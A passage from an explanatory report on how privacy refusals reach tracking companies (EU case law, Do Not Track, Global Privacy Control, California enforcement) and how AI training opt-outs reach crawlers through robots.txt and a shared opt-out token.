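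The Fashion ID judgment made a website jointly responsible with the company whose code it embeds, but only for collecting and sending the data. In *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, completed in 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) infer that each pairing of a website and a tracker is a separate arrangement, for which consent given elsewhere is not enough. Joint controllers must also agree on who does what, but Rasaii and colleagues point out that websites and trackers rarely disclose these agreements, which leaves users unsure whom to hold to account.

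The Court of Justice extended this reasoning to the industry's consent framework in its 2024 *IAB Europe* judgment. It held that a consent string can be personal data when someone can link it to a user, and that IAB Europe shares responsibility for how its members record users' preferences in the string. IAB Europe is not automatically responsible for what advertising companies do with the data afterwards.

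*Proximus* (2022) is the judgment that bears most directly on withdrawal. A subscriber had asked Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, to leave his details out of its telephone directories, but the company had also passed them to other publishers. The Court held that when several companies rely on a single consent, the person who gave it can withdraw it by contacting any one of them. That company must then inform the others with which it exchanged the data.

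Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases personal data to notify each recipient to which it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If a company has to erase data it has made public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data that the person wants links and copies removed.

A newspaper might therefore have to tell the advertising company about Thursday's withdrawal, but these rules give no method for doing so. Kancherla and colleagues note that regulators have set no specific requirements for informing third parties. The newspaper also normally lacks the number the company uses to identify the reader.

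Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius show that IAB Europe's framework did not solve this problem. Suppose the reader withdraws consent and the advertising company's code requests the latest choice from the newspaper's consent platform. The platform replies that the company may no longer read its cookie. If the company obeys, it cannot read the number 48213, so it cannot tell which of its records belongs to the reader. It complies with the cookie rule but continues to hold data that the GDPR may require it to erase.

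### Fines

Regulators can fine companies that track people without valid consent. Singh and colleagues mention penalties of $170 million for Google and $68 million for Facebook over their consent mechanisms. A smaller case from October 2026 involved a refusal that did not work.

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, fined two companies in the Fnac Darty retail group a total of €7 million over Fnac's mobile app. According to CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, the app contained a tracker that users had not consented to. It collected their browsing history and other data to recommend products and train the recommendation algorithm. *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 37,400 people used the app each day and that it kept sending data after users refused consent. If Fnac does not comply within a month, it faces a penalty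 of €10,000 a day.

The campaign group PURR attended the hearing and described Fnac's defence in *La CNIL se penche sur FNAC/Darty* (2026). Fnac argued that people who install a shop's app are asking for recommendations, much as they expect a physical shop to arrange its shelves. It also said that it had originally chosen not to ask for consent, to spare users another request. The rapporteur, who presented the case to CNIL's sanctions panel, replied that recommendations based on past purchases need personal data, unlike arranging shelves. The panel observed that Fnac's revenue had risen even though it stopped using the recommendation tool at the end of 2024.

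The case also took a long time. The privacy organisation noyb complained in 2023, CNIL inspected the app in March 2024, and the fine followed more than two and a half years later.

### What caused the failures?

Browser design caused part of the problem with withdrawals, because a website cannot delete another company's cookie. But it did not require websites to load trackers before a visitor had answered, or to keep a visitor's "yes" in their own storage after the visitor withdrew it. It also did not require Criteo to keep a cookie that it could have deleted.

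A larger part came from how the advertising industry built its systems on top of the browser. Websites contact advertising companies as usual, attach the refusal to the request and trust the recipients to discard the data, which *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) calls "a fundamental design flaw". Each recipient already has the data by the time it processes the refusal, so the refusal works only if every recipient handles it correctly.

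These measurements record what software did, not what anyone intended, so carelessness is harder to separate from dishonesty. Contradictory records within a single website look like mistakes. A banner that hides the reject button is more likely to be deliberate, and Fnac admitted that it had chosen not to ask for consent. Both kinds of failure benefit the company, so it has little reason to look for its own mistakes.

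Weak enforcement helps explain why such failures lasted. Companies changed some practices that regulators could see by opening a web page, such as banners without a reject button. But checking whether a withdrawal reached an advertising company takes specialised software and many hours of work, and even then the company's own servers remain out of view. The studies don't show exactly how to divide the blame, but websites or tracking companies could have prevented most of the measured failures without any change to the browser.

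## Why did some browser-wide refusal signals work better than others?

A browser contacts every company whose content loads on a page, so it can deliver a refusal to all of them, which no single website can do. Browser makers have tried this since about 2011 with two signals that look almost the same, Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control. Most websites ignored Do Not Track, which no law required them to honor. Global Privacy Control is backed by a right in California law, and companies there have paid penalties for ignoring opt-outs, although measured compliance has been low. Some browsers also block third-party cookies, which needs no cooperation from trackers but leaves them other ways to follow people.

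### Do Not Track

A browser with Do Not Track switched on added the line "DNT: 1" to the header of each request, the part that also tells a server which language the reader prefers. When the newspaper's page loaded an advertisement, the advertising company received the refusal in the same request as the number 48213, so no consent platform had to pass it on. The choice also survived when the reader cleared the browser's cookies, which erased the industry's opt-out cookies.

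The header did not specify what the company receiving it had to do. W3C, the body that develops web standards, split its work on the signal into two documents, as Gahnberg recounts in *AI-Control* (2024). One defined the header and caused little trouble, because large browsers already sent it. The other was meant to define what a recipient had to do, but the participants never agreed on it.

Civil society groups and the advertising industry disagreed about what "tracking" meant. The groups wanted the signal to limit data collection. The industry took it as a refusal of targeted advertising that left companies free to go on collecting data. If someone read an article about knee injuries, the first interpretation would have stopped an advertising company from recording the visit, while the industry's would only have stopped it from using the visit to choose an advertisement for knee braces.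 The participants also argued about which data companies could still collect for purposes such as security.

No law settled how companies had to respond to Do Not Track. Its supporters had thought new legislation unnecessary because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, including any that broke a promise to follow a Do Not Track code. But that required an agreed code, and it didn't cover companies that had never promised to follow one.

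In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Some privacy advocates thought most users would want this. Opponents replied that a self-regulatory scheme needed users to make an active choice, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, the consortium behind the AdChoices opt-out page, said its members could ignore the signal from that browser. The objection had some merit, since recipients could no longer tell whether a user had refused tracking or had never opened the settings. It also suited advertisers, who lose much less when few people send the signal than when everyone does. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015.

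The default should have mattered less in Europe, where a person who has made no choice has not consented to tracking. European data protection authorities commented on the draft standard, but Gahnberg thinks they were unlikely to enforce a specification at such an early stage. He reports no legal enforcement of Do Not Track anywhere. The closest case is probably a 2023 ruling by the Berlin Regional Court, which barred LinkedIn from telling users that it did not respond to the signal. The court reasoned that the GDPR lets people object by automated means.

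Most large browsers offered the Do Not Track setting for years, but few websites honoured it. The W3C closed its working group on it in 2019, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) reuses Do Not Track's technical design with a new header line, "Sec-GPC: 1". Its designers avoided the argument over what "tracking" means by leaving the definition to legislators. The specification describes the signal as asserting whatever legal rights a person has to stop companies from selling their data, sharing it or using it for targeted advertising across websites.

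In California those rights come from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020 and lets people tell a business not to sell their personal information or share it for advertising based on their activity elsewhere. *Opt-out Preference Signals (OOPS) Rulemaking Recommendations* (Kim and Grenda, 2026) explains that the signal exercises that right automatically with every business a person deals with online. California's attorney general considered Do Not Track for this purpose in 2020, but noted that people understood it as a request to third parties and that opting out of sales would need a new signal.

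The law puts the duty on the website because the website sells the data. A newspaper that benefits from letting an advertising company collect data on its pages may be selling that data, in which case it has to stop when a reader objects. It can easily do so by leaving out the company's code, since the signal arrives with the browser's first request, before any of that code has loaded.

Outsiders can also check whether a website obeys the signal by loading the page with the signal off and then on, and comparing which companies the browser contacts. This test didn't work for Do Not Track, because the advertising company received the request either way and handled the data on its own servers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, tried to solve this problem with its own Do Not Track policy, which required websites to obtain contractual promises from the third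 parties on their pages.

GPC is still an opt-out. A Californian who has never heard of it gets no protection from it, and a website that honours it may keep collecting data for its own use.

### Enforcement in California

In the first important case, the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed in August 2022 to pay $1.2 million to settle the California attorney general's allegations that it had ignored GPC signals, among other violations. Investigators had used commercially available browser extensions to compare traffic with the signal on and off. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle the attorney general's allegations that it had kept sharing data with advertisers after readers opted out, including article titles that suggested a reader had a serious illness.

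A settlement with Disney followed in February 2026. According to WSGR, an American law firm, it applied the principle that a business which links a person's devices and identifiers for advertising must apply an opt-out to all of them. For example, a viewer who opts out on a laptop should not have to opt out again on a television that the company has already linked to them.

GPC's advantage over Do Not Track is clearer in these enforcement cases than in how websites generally behave. Gahnberg cites a 2023 study by Zimmeck and colleagues in which only 12% of sites indicated compliance with GPC. That figure predates the Healthline and Disney settlements, but in Aziz and Wilson's tests from California in late 2025, opting out made little difference to the loading of advertising content. The two studies measured different things, so they cannot show whether compliance rose in between.

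Since 1 January 2026, California has also required businesses to display on their websites whether they have processed a visitor's signal as a valid opt-out, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026). A message reading "honored" is only the website's own account, but the requirement makes it easier to spot websites that fail to recognise the signal.

From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require browser makers to offer a built-in setting that sends an opt-out signal, as National Law Review's *CALPRIVACY WRAPPED* (2025) reports. Until now, users of most major browsers have had to install an extension to send one. Users will still have to find the setting and turn it on. BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act* points out that a browser maker whose product complies is not liable when a website ignores the signal.

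The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's privacy law alongside the attorney general, is also rewriting its regulations. After inviting comments in the spring, its board voted 4–0 in August 2026 to have staff draft rules. The board opened the rulemaking in November, according to a post listed on *California CPPA Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, a page from the consent-software seller Sourcepoint.

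WSGR describes planned changes to the regulations. They would name GPC as a valid signal, which could also make it easier to recognise in the 13 other states that require businesses to honour universal opt-outs. They would also give an example of how an opt-out applies to profiles without a name, and require more businesses to publish figures on opt-outs, including how many came through a signal.

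The fourth change adds an example showing that a website must act on the signal before it loads trackers that sell or share data. Existing rules require businesses to stop selling or sharing data "as soon as feasibly possible", and no later than 15 business days after the request. The agency believes a website cannot share the data first and then use those 15 days to try to recover it. The example addresses the weakness of many European refusals, which reached companies only after they had received the data.

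The argument about defaults has also returned. In November 2025 the Network Advertising Initiative, an American industry association, supported new rules on opt-out signals but urged the agency to avoid default settings that "predetermine consumer decisions". According to GPC's own documentation, whether a signal sent by default is valid depends on local law. It may be valid where companies need consent to sell data, but not where people are required to object actively.

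### Browsers that block third-party cookies

Apple and Mozilla stopped relying on trackers to cooperate. Apple began restricting tracking cookies in Safari in 2017 and has blocked all third-party cookies by default since 2020. Firefox began blocking cookies from known trackers by default in 2019 and storing cookies separately for each website by default in 2022.

In both browsers, the advertising company cannot use a third-party cookie to link the reader's visits to the newspaper with their visits to the shoe shop. The reader doesn't have to click anything, and neither the newspaper nor the advertising company has to obey a request.

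In January 2020, Google announced that Chrome, the most widely used browser, would phase out third-party cookies within two years. It postponed the change several times, proposed in 2024 to let users choose instead, and decided in April 2025 to keep the cookies without showing users a new prompt. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it had an obvious reason to hesitate. But advertisers and publishers had also objected to losing the cookies, and Britain's competition authority had worried that removing them would strengthen Google's own advertising business against rivals that had less data. When browsers do the blocking, users depend on one browser maker and its commercial interests instead of on thousands of trackers.

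Blocking also covers only one technique. It does not stop first-party tracking cookies or fingerprinting, and companies can pass an identifying code to the next website through a link. If the reader logs in to both the newspaper and the shoe shop with the same email address, the two businesses can match their records on their servers, where no browser can intervene. Safari has responded to some of these techniques, for example by deleting script-set cookies after seven days, and trackers have looked for new methods.

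A browser can block a tracking technique without knowing what a company intends to do with it, so blocking sometimes breaks harmless services such as a shared login. A signal with legal force lets a person refuse a use of their data whatever the technique, but it works only if the company obeys. The two work best together because the signal can cover tracking that a browser can't block, such as matching email addresses on a server, and blocking protects people from companies that ignore the law.

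### The EU's attempt at a binding signal

European law does not clearly oblige websites to obey a refusal sent by a browser. Adopting GPC, the signal used in California, would not be enough to change this, because it concerns the sale and sharing of data, while the EU's consent rule applies as soon as a company stores or reads something on a device. A May 2026 study cited in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) found that GPC could reduce the number of European consent banners but could not eliminate them without a change in the law.

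Germany created a legal framework for services that manage a person's consent choices across websites, but a ministry regulation let websites and trackers ignore those choices. By June 2026, the federal data protection commissioner had certified only one such service, Dachwitz reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026). In the late 2010s, the European Parliament had tried to make a browser signal binding as part of a reform of the ePrivacy rules, but the reform failed after strong industry opposition.

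The European Commission tried again in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus. Its proposed Article 88b of the GDPR would have required websites to let people give or refuse consent through automated, machine-readable signals, and to respect those choices once technical standards were available, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*. Large browser makers would have had four years to offer the signals.

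Unlike Do Not Track, the proposal allowed more than a single yes or no. A reader could have refused tracking in general but allowed it on one website or for one purpose. The proposal also exempted news media, because the Commission did not want to endanger journalism that depends on advertising. A newspaper could therefore have kept showing its banner to readers whose refusal signal a shoe shop would have had to obey.

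The member states' governments removed the article. The Council's Cypriot presidency left it out of a compromise text in June 2026, and the position the Council agreed on 21 October also omits it. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany and France had opposed the article, warning that it could harm the European economy. Germany still voted against the Council's final position, as did Austria and Estonia. Germany's reasons included the lack of a prior impact assessment and what it considered weak protection for trade secrets.

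The Council wants to reduce the need for consent banners rather than introduce a signal. It proposes six exemptions from consent, two of which restate existing ones. Cornelißen explains that the four new ones cover a website's own anonymous audience statistics, audience measurement for media services, technical security, and the measurement of advertisements matched to the page. Cross-site tracking would still need consent. Websites would have to let users refuse with a single click and then wait four months before asking again, instead of the six months the Commission had proposed. Member states would have 24 months to put the rules into national law.

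Campaigners blame lobbying for the loss of Article 88b. noyb, the privacy organisation whose complaint led to the Fnac fine, cites a confidential Google paper that it says argued online advertising would come to a standstill without cookie banners. According to noyb, Google ignored the option to consent to individual websites. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026), written for the campaign group LobbyControl, describes a massive campaign by large technology companies against the EU's privacy rules, with support from Germany and Ireland.

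The timing fits these accounts but does not prove them. noyb itself writes only that "presumably" massive pressure lay behind the governments' demands. noyb also overstates its case when it replies that news publishers would not be affected at all. The exemption would have let a newspaper keep its banner, but the newspaper's targeted advertising may rely on data collected on other websites, which would have had to obey the signal.

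Some companies welcomed the deletion. In iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, the company's head of legal called the Council's direction encouraging and took it as a sign that member states wanted a proper impact assessment first. iubenda sells consent-banner software, so it could have lost business if a signal replaced the banners.

On 10 September 2026 the "Kill the Cookie Banner" coalition of 19 organisations, businesses and academics published an open letter asking the EU institutions to restore Article 88b. The coalition includes noyb, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the European Consumer Organisation. The letter calls the article the only simplification in the package that would benefit people. It also mentions Advanced Data Protection Control, a signal that noyb helped to develop, which lets users consent to particular companies and purposes as well as refuse.

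The coalition's remaining hope is the European Parliament, which has more than 1,000 amendments to the package to consider. Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027. Even if it restores the article then, the duty to obey signals would begin only after standards bodies had agreed on a format, so European users are unlikely to have a binding signal for several years.

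### What the two signals suggest for AI training

Gahnberg wrote his comparison of Do Not Track and GPC for a 2024 workshop on AI training opt-outs, held by the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical development. He begins with two kinds of problem that a standard can solve.

In a coordination problem, everyone gains by following the same rule, so nobody has much reason to break it. His example is the Internet Protocol, which lets computers exchange data across networks. A company that used a different protocol would only cut itself off. In a collaboration problem, a good result depends on several parties working together, and at least one of them would gain by breaking the rule. Fairtrade labels address this kind of problem. They let producers charge more for goods made under better conditions, but only if someone checks that producers meet those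 conditions.

An AI training opt-out involves both a coordination problem and a collaboration problem. Creators and developers need a common format for the refusal, and developers have to obey it even though the refused material is valuable to them. Gahnberg expects a developer to compare the value of the material with the consequences of taking it against the creator's wishes, and those may be close to zero if nobody notices. The two problems also affect each other, since developers can use a signal's ambiguity as an excuse to ignore it.

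Do Not Track gave browsers and websites a common signal but failed to get websites to cooperate with it. Gahnberg concludes that an AI opt-out should rest on clearly defined legal rights, that outsiders must be able to monitor compliance, and that its designers should involve the authorities who would enforce it. Copyright gives an AI opt-out a stronger legal basis than Do Not Track had, although courts are still deciding how it applies to AI training.

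His conclusions are sensible, but two cases cannot show which condition matters most. GPC had a legal right behind it, put the duty on a party outsiders could observe, and had officials who wanted to enforce it. One of its developers, Ashkan Soltani, went on to run California's privacy agency. The 12% compliance figure suggests that even together, these advantages did not produce quick results.

Gahnberg also points out that AI opt-outs reverse the roles. In tracking, the client (the reader's browser) sends the refusal to a server. In crawling, the website's server states the refusal, and the crawler is the client that should obey it. A browser acts for the person refusing, so it can block a cookie if the refusal doesn't work, whereas a crawler acts for the company that wants the data. The website still controls its own server, so it can try to withhold the page.

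The reversal also affects how a signal spreads. A few browser makers could give Do Not Track to millions of people in one update, but Gahnberg sees no comparable intermediary to spread an entirely new AI training signal. A signal built on robots.txt would avoid much of this difficulty because crawlers and websites already use that file.

Monitoring compliance with AI crawling opt-outs looks harder than it was for GPC. A website's server logs can show that a crawler fetched a page despite an opt-out, but Gahnberg questions whether regulators could use such logs to check large numbers of websites, as California did with browser extensions. The logs also record only requests to the site, so they cannot show whether anyone trained a model on the page.

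Creators may also want to say more than yes or no, for example by allowing non-commercial models but not commercial ones. The designers of a signal also have to decide whether it means that crawlers may not collect a page or that developers may not train on it. Privacy groups and advertisers never settled this question of collection or use for Do Not Track.

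## How does an AI training opt-out reach a crawler?

Most AI training opt-outs reach a crawler through robots.txt, a text file that a compliant crawler reads before it fetches anything else on a website. So far, websites have had to refuse AI crawlers one by one. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single entry that would refuse training by all four, although none of them honoured it yet. In either case the crawler reads the refusal when it fetches a page, but the decision to train on that page may come much later and from another company.

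### The robots.txt file

Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when a badly behaved crawler could overload a web server. It remained an informal convention until September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version. Koster, Illyes and colleagues wrote this version, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, which engineers usually call RFC 9309.

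The file must be at the top level of a host, at the newspaper's web address followed by "/robots.txt", and it covers only that host. If the newspaper keeps its photographs on a separate subdomain, that subdomain needs its own file.

The rules in the file are grouped by crawler. Each group starts with one or more "User-agent" lines, which name the crawlers it applies to. "Disallow" and "Allow" lines then list the paths that those crawlers should not fetch or may fetch. A crawler follows the group that lists its own name, such as GPTBot. If there is no such group, it follows the one marked with an asterisk, which stands for every crawler the file does not name. If that group is missing too, the crawler may fetch everything. Crawlers can work from a saved copy of the file, normally for up to 24 hours, so a new refusal may take a day to reach them.

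Koster and colleagues state in the standard that these rules are not a form of access authorisation. The web server does not check whether a crawler has read the file, and a crawler that never opens it gets the same pages as one that does. Koster and colleagues also warn that listing a path in the file makes that path public. To keep a page private, a website needs a barrier such as a password.

### Refusing AI crawlers by name

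Suppose the newspaper wants to appear in search results but not in training data. Its robots.txt file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot and ClaudeBot collect training data for OpenAI and Anthropic, and CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl's public archive. If a website's robots.txt file lists these crawlers with the rule "Disallow: /", the rule covers the whole site, and they should fetch no articles. *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for website owners by AI観測ラボ, explains that OpenAI uses a separately named crawler, OAI-SearchBot, for ChatGPT's search feature, so a website can refuse training and still appear in the search results.

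Google-Extended is a name that a site can list in its robots.txt file to tell Google whether it may train future versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model, on the site's pages. It has no crawler of its own, so Google's ordinary crawler fetches the pages and Google then checks the file for the name. According to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*, the setting does not affect whether a site appears in Google Search.

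In the last group, the newspaper asks all other crawlers to stay out of the drafts folder. This group does not apply to OAI-SearchBot, because a crawler named in the file follows only the group that names it. OAI-SearchBot may therefore fetch the drafts unless the newspaper repeats the "Disallow: /drafts/" line in that crawler's group.

Suppose a new AI company launches a crawler named FreshBot in January. FreshBot reads the file, does not find its name and follows the last group. It can download every published article for training without breaking any rules. To stop it, the newspaper has to notice the visits, find out what FreshBot is for and add its name to the file. By then, FreshBot may already have copied the whole site.

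The newspaper could instead disallow everything in the last group and name only the crawlers it welcomes. This would bar FreshBot, but it would also bar any new search engine or web archive the newspaper had not heard of.

Maintaining such lists was a common complaint at the Internet Architecture Board's 2024 workshop on AI opt-outs. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (RFC 9969; Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records that publishers had to ask each AI company how to opt out, then keep watching for new companies and policy changes, and that one participant said this left no one better off.

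### One entry for several companies

The entry that the four companies backed would replace most of that list with two lines:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The proposal comes from Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic and submitted it to the IETF on the day of the announcements. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* calls "__usage_ai-training" a policy token, meaning a word that stands for a purpose instead of a program. No crawler has that name, but every participating company is supposed to look for the group that uses it, whatever its own crawlers are called. A website can add "Allow" lines for parts of the site it is happy to have in training data, such as a press kit.

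The token uses only characters that RFC 9309 permits in a crawler's name, so software that can read an ordinary group can read this one too. Some software skips lines it does not recognise, so it could miss a new kind of line. According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Google's software skips such lines.

The entry concerns what a company does with a page after fetching it, whereas an ordinary group is a request not to fetch the page at all. GPTBot could therefore respect the token and still request every article. A newspaper that objects to the visits themselves, perhaps because they burden its server, still has to refuse each crawler by name.

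A general "User-Agent: *" group does not count as a training opt-out, even if it disallows the whole site. The asterisk covers only crawlers, and the token is not a crawler. Under the draft, a website without a group for the token has stated no preference about training. Sasson reports that Kelley acknowledges no robots.txt file published so far has stated one.

This rule makes sense because many websites wrote their general group years ago to keep search engines out of login pages or unfinished articles, without AI in mind. The draft treats an "Allow" line under the token as a preference in favour of training. If the general group counted, a site that had written "Allow: /" to let search engines in would seem to be inviting AI developers to train on its work.

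But the rule also means that a website that has asked every crawler to stay away has not refused training. Crawlers that comply won't fetch its pages, but a developer that gets a copy elsewhere and then checks for the token will find no objection. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a complaint from Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, that the draft treats training as permitted until someone opts out. Having no preference is formally different from giving permission, but a developer that trains on everything nobody has refused will treat the two alike.

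### When the companies will start, and what they will cover

The companies agreed on the entry but not on a date or on everything it covers. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) compares their announcements.

| Company | Start | What the entry will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training |
| Google | Early 2027 | Training future Gemini models, and grounding in Gemini Apps and Vertex AI |
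| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training foundational generative AI models |
| Anthropic | Work has begun, no date given | AI training, as the draft describes it |

Grounding means giving a trained model material from the web while it answers a question. For example, a chatbot might look up the newspaper's article on knee injuries and summarise it for someone who asked about knee pain.

Google will treat a website that uses the shared entry as if it had also disallowed Google-Extended, unless the site mentions Google-Extended separately. Google-Extended controls both training and grounding, and Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse only one. A newspaper that uses the shared entry only to refuse training will therefore also disappear as a source for answers in the Gemini app. It could explicitly allow Google-Extended, but that would presumably permit training as well.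 The AI summaries in Google Search have a separate opt-out.

Microsoft will let websites control training through the shared entry and grounding through a new setting on each page. It will allow grounding by default. A website can also allow grounding in Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but refuse it in the grounding services Microsoft sells to other businesses. Microsoft says that sites can refuse either use or both and remain eligible for Bing's search results (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*).

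Some websites could lose protection during Microsoft's changeover. They currently use the page tags NoArchive and NoCache to opt out of AI uses by Microsoft, but these tags will stop working for this purpose on 1 March 2027. Sasson points out that Microsoft will ignore the tags across a whole site as soon as it detects one of the new settings. If the newspaper updates its sports pages first, its news pages may be unprotected until it updates them too.

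OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the company's support as voluntary and says its existing crawler controls will continue to apply. It does not explain what OpenAI will do if a website refuses training through the shared entry but allows GPTBot. Kelley made Anthropic's commitment in an email to the IETF working group.

Other AI developers have promised less. Meta has not committed to the token, according to Abu-Fadel, although a spokesperson said the company supported publishers' ability to express preferences.

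### Is the shared entry a standard?

Alissa Cooper, director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, stresses in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that the draft has no formal status. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, she explains, and people submit more than 1,000 a year. The IETF's AI Preferences working group, set up in early 2025 to develop signals of this kind, has not yet considered this one. The group had already adopted two other drafts, one defining the uses that a website can refuse and one describing how to attach a refusal to a page.

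Cooper nevertheless thinks the entry could become the standard in practice. If the largest search and AI companies read it and websites add it to their files, the IETF's decision may hardly matter. Springer objects to this, calling the companies' joint support for an unreviewed draft "the antithesis" of the standards process. The wording could still change. The draft expires in May 2027 unless Kelley renews it, and KIberblick's *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (2026) reports that Kelley said the interpretation of the signals may develop along with the standard.

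Cooper also criticizes the draft's omissions. It has no equivalent entry for search, although Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market and could have made it simple for a website to declare that it accepts search but refuses training. The draft also doesn't cover inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers, and Cooper writes that the industry's attention has moved there from training. A newspaper could lose more from inference than from training, because someone who reads a chatbot's summary of an article may never visit the site.

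Despite these gaps, the entry would save the newspaper from having to find new crawlers at any company that joins, and FreshBot's owner could join by reading two lines. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with publishers, told reporters that the token was "window dressing" but still worth having as one more tool.

### Other signals

The working group's own draft, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), uses a new line instead of a new name. A website writes "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" in robots.txt. It can also put the same line in the header that its server sends with each page.

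Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, published a similar extension of robots.txt in September 2025. Its Content Signals let a site separately allow or refuse search, the use of its pages as input for AI answers, and AI training. A site that accepts search but refuses training writes "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no". In *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, a policy brief for the think tank Open Future, Keller (2026) expected the format to spread because Cloudflare can deploy it on many sites at once and also block crawlers. But wide use by websites doesn't oblige AI companies to follow the signals. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare Tries To Give Sites A Way To Block Google AI Overviews*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said at the launch that Google had not agreed to follow them.

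The Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) follows EU copyright law more closely. A website can set the value "tdm-reservation" to 1 in a separate file, a server header or a page's code, and can add a link to its licensing terms. The reservation covers text and data mining in general, so it also opts the site out of uses unrelated to generative AI.

Creators can also put a refusal inside a file. The main metadata standard for news photographs has a field for data mining permissions, and a related system attaches signed statements about AI training to images and other media. Unlike a line in robots.txt, this kind of refusal stays with the file when someone copies it to another website. But participants at the 2024 workshop pointed out that software often strips metadata to make files smaller or protect privacy. Plain text also has nowhere to store metadata.

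Another method is a central registry that identifies a work by its digital fingerprint, even after someone has moved the work or removed its metadata. Music and photography already use registries, but workshop participants doubted that one could cover the whole internet. Spawning, which ran a "Do Not Train" registry, appears to have shut down in the summer of 2025, along with its registry.

A website can use several of these signals at once, but each works only with crawlers whose operators support it. The IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a recipient "will remain ignorant" of a preference in a format it does not recognise. A photographer may therefore have clearly and validly refused training without the developer knowing.

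### What counts as training, search or AI use?

The AI Preferences group expected to finish its work by August 2025. That May, it adopted a draft vocabulary based on a proposal by Open Future, but progress stalled after a July meeting. Keller, who co-edits the vocabulary, identifies several disagreements that kept the participants from settling it.

Publishers worried about losing visits wanted a category for the use of their work by finished models. AI developers opposed this. Some public interest groups also worried that a website could then try to control what people do with pages they are free to read, such as asking an AI tool to summarise one. Copyright law does not normally give publishers that much control.

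Publishers wanted to refuse AI uses of their work but stay in search results. Companies that run both search engines and AI models replied that ordinary search now depends on AI. If a newspaper refused all AI training, for instance, a search engine might be unable to use its articles to train the system that ranks results. A broad definition of training could therefore remove the newspaper from search, while a narrow one could still allow AI products that publishers regard as competitors. The search companies know their own systems best, but they also benefit from a definition of search that includes their AI features.

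The participants also disagreed about a general category covering all text and data mining. Supporters argued that creators needed it because generative AI had appeared before anyone could refuse it by name, and the next technology might do the same. Opponents thought it would restrict too many legitimate uses. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supports a binding browser signal against tracking but takes a different view of restrictions on crawling. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) defends automated access on its behalf because journalists and researchers use it to report the news and find security flaws.

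Fear of legal consequences made compromise harder. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code for AI developers that referred to robots.txt and possible later versions of it. Some participants feared that Europe would turn whatever the group wrote into a worldwide obligation. Keller thinks they misread the code, but their fear added to the mistrust.

At the end of 2025 the group's chairs cut the vocabulary to two categories, the training of foundation models and something close to traditional search. The September 2026 version had three, according to *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026), and AI観測ラボ lists them as training, search and use in AI answers. By November, Cooper reports, the group had nearly settled its definition of training and provisionally agreed most of its definition of search, but it was still arguing about AI use. As with "tracking" in the Do Not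 Track debate, each side wants a definition that favours it on the uses it cares about most.

### From the crawl to the model

Even a clear opt-out signal can fail to reach the company that trains the model. Nottingham and Krishnan report that workshop participants saw this gap between crawling and training as perhaps the most significant problem with opt-outs.

Suppose CCBot fetches the newspaper's article in June, when the newspaper's robots.txt contains no refusal. In September, the newspaper adds the sample file and the shared entry. The following spring, a developer downloads Common Crawl's June archive and trains a model on it. The developer's own crawler has never visited the newspaper's site, so it has never read the file. The archived article does not contain the new refusal either, because robots.txt is separate from the pages it covers.

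A robots.txt line that refuses GPTBot applies only to that crawler, so OpenAI could still obtain the article from an archive or a data seller. Bannister objects to the shared entry mainly because the four companies have not promised to avoid material from Common Crawl or from businesses that scrape websites for others.

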